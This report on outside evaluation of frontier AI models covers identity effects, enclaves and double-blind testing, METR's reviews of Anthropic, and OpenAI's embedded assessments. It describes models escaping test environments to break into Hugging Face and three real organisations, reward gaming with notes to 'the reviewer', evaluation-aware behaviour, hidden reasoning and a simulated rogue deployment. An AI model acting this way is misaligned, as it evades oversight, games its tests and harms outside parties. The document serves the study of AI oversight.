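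A few names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. A drop that large is very unlikely to be a chance result of testing so many names. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious.

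Zhong and colleagues then used Askell's name with 24 models from six families. It lowered confidence in the dilemmas in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the identities with the largest effects may differ between models. When the researchers tried all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th.

An evaluator who read the model's reasoning would rarely have noticed the effect. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials and suspected it was being evaluated in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user far more often.

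A shift of one or two points would change few decisions about releasing a model, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But evaluators often work from accounts that identify their employer, and their test scenarios use made-up names. They could check whether these identities affect the results by repeating some tests under several others, including ordinary ones. They would need accounts that don't reveal who they are, but they wouldn't need access to activations.

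### Before and after the final version

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release, when the developer's staff may already have been using it for some time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three risks that such tests can come too late to prevent: someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use.

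In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder, they took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to their test. In an X post reported by Axios that month, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

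A test of the final version also covers only one product. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep many others, including research models, customised versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. And if a company gives the released model a new tool or relaxes a filter, a report that was accurate last month may no longer describe it.

The AI Security Institute has suggested testing a model at several points, such as when it outperforms earlier models during training or when the developer adds a significant feature. METR has tried assessing internal use separately from any release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

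Training records can reveal problems that are no longer visible in the finished model. A model might write openly about gaming its rewards halfway through training but no longer write about it by the end. Training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model not to write about it. An evaluator who tests only the final version may not be able to tell which happened.

Anthropic's August post gives two examples of what such records contain. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic also discovered that in some training runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An outside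 evaluator who relies on the written reasoning would want to know about the mistake.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine this evidence in stages. Developers could begin by running an evaluator's tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Later, evaluators could inspect samples of the training data and a log of what the developer did when something went wrong. The log matters because a developer that retrains a model whenever its reasoning looks bad may remove the warning signs without fixing the cause.

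Apollo Research is very uncertain whether hidden misaligned goals would be easier to spot during training. Nobody has yet found a model that consistently pursues such goals in ordinary use, so evaluators have no known case to test their methods on. The proposal makes most sense as a series of small trials, perhaps on old training runs whose secrets have lost much of their value.

### What outside testing puts at risk

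Developers have reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

The right way to protect a developer's secrets depends on what the evaluator might learn. Apollo Research points out that some information is valuable only in bulk. A competitor would need a huge number of reasoning traces to train its own model on them, so the developer can keep the traces on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. But a new training method might fit into two sentences that an evaluator could remember, so developers can protect it only by restricting who learns it and having those people sign confidentiality agreements.

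Attackers may also target the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In one, someone stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing. In the other, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. A bug had exposed some unpublished data, including data from sensitive models, but METR found no sign that the attackers had reached it.

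METR already kept its most sensitive information behind extra barriers. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and expanded its monitoring. The incidents show that an evaluator needs professional security before a developer gives it deeper access, though they don't show that an evaluator has leaked a developer's secrets.

Testing can also harm people outside both organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test environment, run by an outside company, that had internet access by mistake, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident with its own models at the same testing company.

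These models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Black-box access was enough to cause the harm. Refusing to share a model's activations with evaluators helps protect the developer's secrets, but it doesn't protect everyone else from an unrestricted model acting on a network.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. By default, testers must seal the environment from the internet and check the seal before each evaluation. They must also tell the model what it may attack and monitor it as it works. Anthropic says it follows the same rules. Outside review also helped to find a further incident that the first search had missed, because Anthropic came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

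Good tests are expensive even before an evaluator pays for security. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers sell them, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Evaluators also told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A developer could fix both problems with little risk to its secrets.

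Twenty business days is a long time to hold back a finished model, and the developer may change it in the meantime. Evaluators can shorten the delay by examining checkpoints and training records during training. They would still need to test the final version, but they could have their methods ready and know what to focus on.

The shortage of experts may be harder to solve. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so at least one evaluator can afford to grow. But many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. This seems a reasonable compromise while the field is small.

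The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. Apollo Research agrees that developers understand their training runs better than outsiders can, but argues that outside evaluators can specialise in detecting deception and apply what they learn across several companies.

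Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any arrangement for deeper access has to prevent the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from copying the test.

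## Can a secret test be run on a secret model?

A secret test can be run on a secret model, but so far this has been done only on a modest scale. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outside groups tested one of Google DeepMind's smaller models inside sealed hardware, without Google seeing the questions or the testers seeing the model. The testers still had to trust Google on several points, and readers need further evidence that the tested model is the one customers use.

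### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Each party has information that it wants to keep private (P) and information that it needs from the other (R). The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer)

The first overlap includes the model's weights and details of its design and training. The second includes the test questions. A developer doesn't have to read them to have its model tested, but it wants assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the testers do, which reveals the questions.

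The public needs proof that the right test was run on the right model. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to build in a way to detect tests, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system.

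### Contracts and intermediaries

The easiest solution is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep the questions that the evaluator sends through its ordinary interface. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computers and phones, requires such terms for its hidden set. Whoever runs the model must agree not to train on the material, inspect it by hand, or keep it longer than the service needs to operate.

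A contract costs little beyond legal work and works with a model of any size. But the developer receives every question in readable form, and the evaluator may have no way to check that the developer keeps its promise. An honest developer could also break it by accident if one copy stays in a log that is later used for training. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators have little power to demand better terms while testing is voluntary, because the developer can decline to take part.

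A trusted third party could instead take the model from one side and the questions from the other, run the test and report the score. NIST already does much of this for face recognition software. Both sides would have to trust the third party completely, and one break-in could expose both the model and the questions. The third party would also need enough computing power to run the model and enough security to protect it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

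### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the chip can also sign a proof, called an attestation, that the enclave is running the expected code.

The proof relies on fingerprints, also called hashes. A fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the file. A test in an enclave then goes as follows:

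1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
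5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. Then a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

The developer's code for running the model may be secret too, and secret code could copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of its code while a program checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

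Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, believe that it won't conspire with the cloud company, and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, cite several successful attacks on enclaves and suggest running the test on chips from different manufacturers. This would make the score harder to forge, but it would also make a leak more likely. If each manufacturer's chip had an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, forging the same score on two chips would require flaws in both, a chance of 0.04%. A flaw in either could leak the model and the questions, a chance of about 4%.

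### The Gemini pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the open-source program PySyft, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side put a real secret at risk. The evaluator could also see the model's design. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and three seconds, including 71 seconds of computing.

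The 2026 pilot used real secret questions and a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

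The technical report by Trask and colleagues acknowledges three gaps:

- Google's code for running the model included secret parts that AVERI couldn't inspect and that the approved-function check didn't cover. Rewriting them would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted the risk.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it exactly, because the process uses private signing keys.
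- Google's own services checked and signed the attestation.

An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company. In this pilot, Google owned the cloud, developed the model and verified the attestation. The arrangement makes it much less likely that the questions will end up in training data by accident, but it would not satisfy someone who suspected Google of trying to read them.

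Google and its partners wrote the report, and it gives no scores, so readers learn that the test ran but not how safe the model was. Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would halt a model that tampered with its own test, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the chip takes these fingerprints when the software loads, so it would need further checks to catch later changes.

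Secrecy on both sides can also make a test worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more problems if it had known more about their methods. PySyft partly addresses this by letting the developer upload a fake model and the tester upload fake questions, which the other side can use to find bugs before the real test.

A similar approach is already used in medicine. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a service that tests medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026).

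### Speed and size

Running a model in an enclave no longer has to be slow. Trask and colleagues did not measure the slowdown in the Gemini pilot, but cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on newer chips by running the same models with the protection on and off. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on the largest model in the three papers. Asad, Grunseid, McCann-Sayles and Verma all work for companies that sell enclave technology.

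| Trial | Model | Hardware | Extra cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Four ordinary processor cores | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four Nvidia B200s | About 1.5% less output |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia H200s | 6.7% more time, or 33.4% with access to internal activity |

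The 2025 prototype was slow mainly because it used no graphics processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the same model produced 202 on a graphics processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but this figure leaves out the enclave itself. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the graphics processor, differ by a factor of about 48.

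On newer hardware, the slowdown comes mostly from encrypting the messages that processors send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds outside an enclave and 15.7 inside. As a result, a simulated step with about 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long inside the enclave. When the software recorded the whole sequence and replayed it with a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. A badly configured system can therefore lose 30% to 40% of its speed, while a well-configured one would lose 1% to 3%.

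White-box testing can't yet take full advantage of this. The tool that Pour Demain used to copy a model's internal activity doesn't work with recorded sequences, so the computer has to send every instruction separately. In one set of timings, ordinary use took 0.445 seconds outside an enclave, while a white-box test took 1.567 seconds outside and 2.168 seconds inside. The test inside the enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use outside it, but most of the added time came from the testing tool.

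The largest models are harder to fit on one machine. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters if each takes one byte. Anything much larger needs several machines, and neither trial measured that setup. Older chips also have weaker protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The next generation encrypts both.

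Running a secret test on a secret model currently takes more human time than computing time. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacles are legal agreements and code review.

### Proofs and encrypted computation

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the weights. This would stop the developer from swapping models, but the schemes Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

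Another method is to compute on encrypted data. In *PrivDNN* (2026), the model's owner encrypts part of the model and sends it to the data owner, who can run it but can't read the encrypted part. The data owner still learns the model's architecture and some of its parameters, and only the model's owner can decrypt the output. The method also assumes both sides follow the rules, even if they are curious about each other's secrets.

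The two sides can also calculate a score jointly without either showing the other its full input. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani, 2025) describes a protocol that does this for a buyer who wants to know how useful a dataset would be for training a model. It takes up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. If a model with ten million parameters took 15 minutes and the time grew in proportion to size, a model the size of GLM-5.1 would take about two years. Enclaves are the only one of these technical methods currently practical for frontier models.

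### A test with a published fingerprint

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still let readers check later that it didn't change them. Suppose it writes 400 questions about medicine. It puts the questions, answers, scoring program and test settings into one file, along with a long random number that stops anyone from confirming a guess at the contents. It then publishes the file's cryptographic fingerprint in a public log that nobody can edit.

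A month later, the evaluator runs the test in an enclave, using a design like that of Schnabl and colleagues. The enclave signs a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the test and the enclave's software. After another year, the evaluator publishes the file.

| Date | Published | What a reader can verify | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The test's fingerprint | The evaluator had fixed the contents of some file by this date | Whether the file contains a sensible test |
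| 1 April 2027 | A signed record with a score of 62% | A genuine chip ran the listed software, and the test is the one fixed in March | Whether the questions are good, and whether the developer had already seen them |
| 1 April 2028 | The full file | The questions match the fingerprint, and experts can check the answers | Whether customers ever used the tested model |

If experts find in 2028 that the answer key is wrong on 20 of the 400 questions, the correct score could be anywhere from 57% to 67%. They need the model's individual answers to calculate it. The enclave should therefore also sign a fingerprint of those answers in 2027, so that nobody can alter them undetected before the evaluator releases them with the questions.

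Either side could also publish results selectively. The evaluator could commit to ten tests in advance and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted, or the developer could have ten versions of its model tested and publish only one score. Readers could detect this if the enclave automatically logged every run.

To show that customers get the tested model, the developer would have to serve them from an enclave too. Each reply could then carry a signature with the model's fingerprint, which a customer could compare with the one in the test record. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report published by FAR.AI, says proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods.

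If a fingerprint covers only the model's weights, the developer could change the system prompt or the safety filters and the fingerprint would still match. If it covers the whole system, even the smallest update breaks the match, and someone has to decide whether the old score still applies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that security hardware could also prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. That would help with models that a company uses internally and never sells.

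### Giving internal tests to outside runners

Under a proposal from May 2026, AI companies would submit their internal tests to independent organisations, which would run them on every company's models. The questions would stay private, but the results would be public. For example, OpenAI could contribute the hidden part of GDPval, and Anthropic could contribute its tests of whether agents misbehave. Each company would give the organisations access to a new model at least a week before release. The organisations would be non-profits with several funders, and the companies would have no seats on their boards.

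Outside testers already run some benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the model on its semi-private set. Google DeepMind calculated the Humanity's Last Exam score itself. Extending outside testing to benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam would be fairly easy and would remove many of the differences in tools and settings between companies' published scores.

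Companies have more reason to refuse when the tests are their own. Under the proposal, the runners would use each developer's ordinary interface, so OpenAI's hidden tasks would pass through Google's and Anthropic's servers. Contracts could forbid those companies from keeping the tasks, but OpenAI would be trusting its direct competitors to comply. Enclaves would be safer, once they can hold the largest models.

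A company could also submit only the tests on which its models do well, or train its models for a test before submitting it. Whoever runs the tests could reduce both problems by leaving each company out of the ranking on its own test and publishing every result. They could also check the answer key.

Having experts grade one model on GDPval's 1,100 hidden tasks would cost about $850,000 at the same rates as for the public tasks. A smaller random sample would be enough for most purposes.

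The proposal's supporters point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They initially complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. AI companies may also join once a competitor benefits from joining, or once large customers require outside testing.

Tests of deception and cheating would be a good place to start, because companies would give away less of commercial value than with tests of professional work, and readers currently have almost no way to compare models on these behaviours. Whoever runs the tests would have to use the same scenarios and settings for every model, and report how often each one seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

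## What have outside reviewers found, and on whose terms?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with AI companies that their models posed little catastrophic risk at the time. But twice in 2026, METR found that Anthropic's public case was weaker or less certain than it looked. The companies set the terms of these reviews, deciding which records reviewers could read and usually keeping the right to remove confidential material before publication.

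### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR saw the survey questions and other unpublished material, and judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

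The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even if all 16 people had chosen "unlikely", readers would have learned only that nobody put the chance at 50% or higher, which doesn't show that the risk is very low.

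Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five before making the claim, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

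Anthropic followed up only with staff whose survey answers implied higher risk. If six people had misread the question, three overstating the model's ability and three understating it, correcting only the overstatements would make the model look weaker than the staff as a whole believed. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also criticised the survey's wording, because Anthropic opened by telling staff it would use the survey to rule a danger level in or out, and in the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

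METR had other objections that a better survey would not have answered. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, but gave no argument that models would automate AI research before, for example, dangerous biology. It also considered only full automation. AI progress could still speed up greatly if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

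METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the public won't have used the next model before its release, so Anthropic would need other evidence to justify releasing it.

METR began the review on 6 March and gave Anthropic two versions on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it then stood, and METR recommends reading that one. The updated version keeps the overall judgement but drops two complaints, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the missing answer and to describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest". METR published both versions, which showed readers the faults Anthropic planned to fix in response to the review.

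Anthropic had a general veto over publication, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. It also had the right to redact sensitive information, which it did not use. But METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the result had never appeared.

### The stronger case from 2025

METR had been more satisfied with an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by putting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine sabotage routes Anthropic considered contributed little risk, and found the evidence mostly adequate.

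In 2025, Anthropic could cite more kinds of evidence: capability tests, an alignment audit, experiments with models built to misbehave, and observations of models already in use. Opus 4 also made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, which made an elaborate plot implausible. By February 2026, the company's tests no longer showed clear limits of that kind, and it relied on the survey instead.

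METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in 2025 was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might do simple misaligned reasoning, or notice that it was being tested, without writing this down. But METR thought this was unlikely to lead to serious sabotage by a model with such limited abilities.

For this review, METR read the unredacted risk report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers. METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust.

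Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and, on balance, justified, since they covered commercial secrets or information that people could misuse. It also identified the few that mattered to its conclusions. Readers still could not see the hidden passages, but an outside reviewer who had seen them could say how much was missing.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the review prompted more changes than the difference in the totals suggests.

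### Testing the company's defences

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR did more than check a company's written argument. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude. The tester had to work out how to start a rogue deployment, in which a model runs without the company's permission, and avoid getting caught.

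80,000 Hours breaks the risk into motive, opportunity and means. A model might want more computing power, find an opening in loosely supervised agents, and be capable enough in some respects to use that opening, even if it is inept in others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites METR's report for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover everywhere it runs a model, and staff may respond badly to a warning. Tests of the model alone would not reveal either problem.

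### Whether companies act on the findings

Companies rarely document a specific response to outside evaluators' findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Casper, Singh and colleagues, covers 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results that might indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own standards.

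Of those findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25 of them, or 14%. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Anthropic's correction to the wording of its survey result would presumably not have qualified.

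The strict definition makes the study better evidence about accountability than about safety. Companies may fix a fault without crediting the evaluator who found it. If they had quietly fixed half of the other 154 faults, the share with a response would have been 57%, but the study's figure would still have been 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, so they can't tell how much good the evaluations did.

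Governments did little more with the results. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. Even a duty to reply in writing would help, because a company that disagreed with a finding could explain why and other researchers could judge the explanation.

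### The promise of employee-like access

Before the autumn of 2026, outside testers often had only a few days with a nearly finished model. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It also tested a model called Argon, which misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested much more often. At one point Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". These remarks made Apollo Research less confident that the improvement was real.

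In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had recently alarmed the field. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. That delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's tests are badly designed, because publishing that finding would help few attackers and might help other companies fix their own tests.

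Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising embedded evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove. It warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked sufficient access or resources, or if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

### METR inside Anthropic

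METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what deep access can add. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the difference.

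In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

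The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible given uncertainty this large. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AP (2026) also led with the doubling. Anthropic's best estimate was almost at the threshold, but readers of its public report could easily have thought the threshold was some way off. They learned otherwise because METR had read both versions of the report.

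METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought the company appeared to have crossed it already.

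Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the best evidence for them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions are a bigger problem here than they were in 2025 because the evidence was harder to interpret. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers would mainly need to know that the reviewer was honest if the evidence were a simple count of failures, but here they also need to know whether other experts would interpret the evidence the same way.

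An expiry date on redactions would reduce the problem, since many technical secrets lose their value within a year or two. Anthropic might release some details sooner, as it did with its training loss curve a month after METR's assessment.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI described these pilot assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this may be true but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised in September.

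The table compares the terms of two of the pilots with those of METR's work at Anthropic. A dash means the term is not clear from public information.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards |
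| Length | A few months | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and supplies devices and workspace |
| Company approval of staff | – | – | Required |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR can disclose redactions and their effect on its findings | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

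Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to an outside check on private evaluations. Transluce staff will review some of the tests that OpenAI uses to look for misbehaviour after the later stages of training. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, OpenAI's safety arguments and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also run some of their own tests.

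Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's test for deception catches 90% of cases in a released model and 40% in an unreleased one. Transluce could report both results to OpenAI but publish only the 90% figure. The unreleased model may matter more, because OpenAI's staff could already be using it and no outsider can test it without the company's help.

OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to show Transluce the failed runs of a test, for example, readers would know to be careful about any favourable conclusion on that test. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

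Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also keep an accurate account out of the report if an employee is the only source. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

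METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the saved models and training records. OpenAI also says, in the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, that it and METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and have provisionally agreed on a second test.

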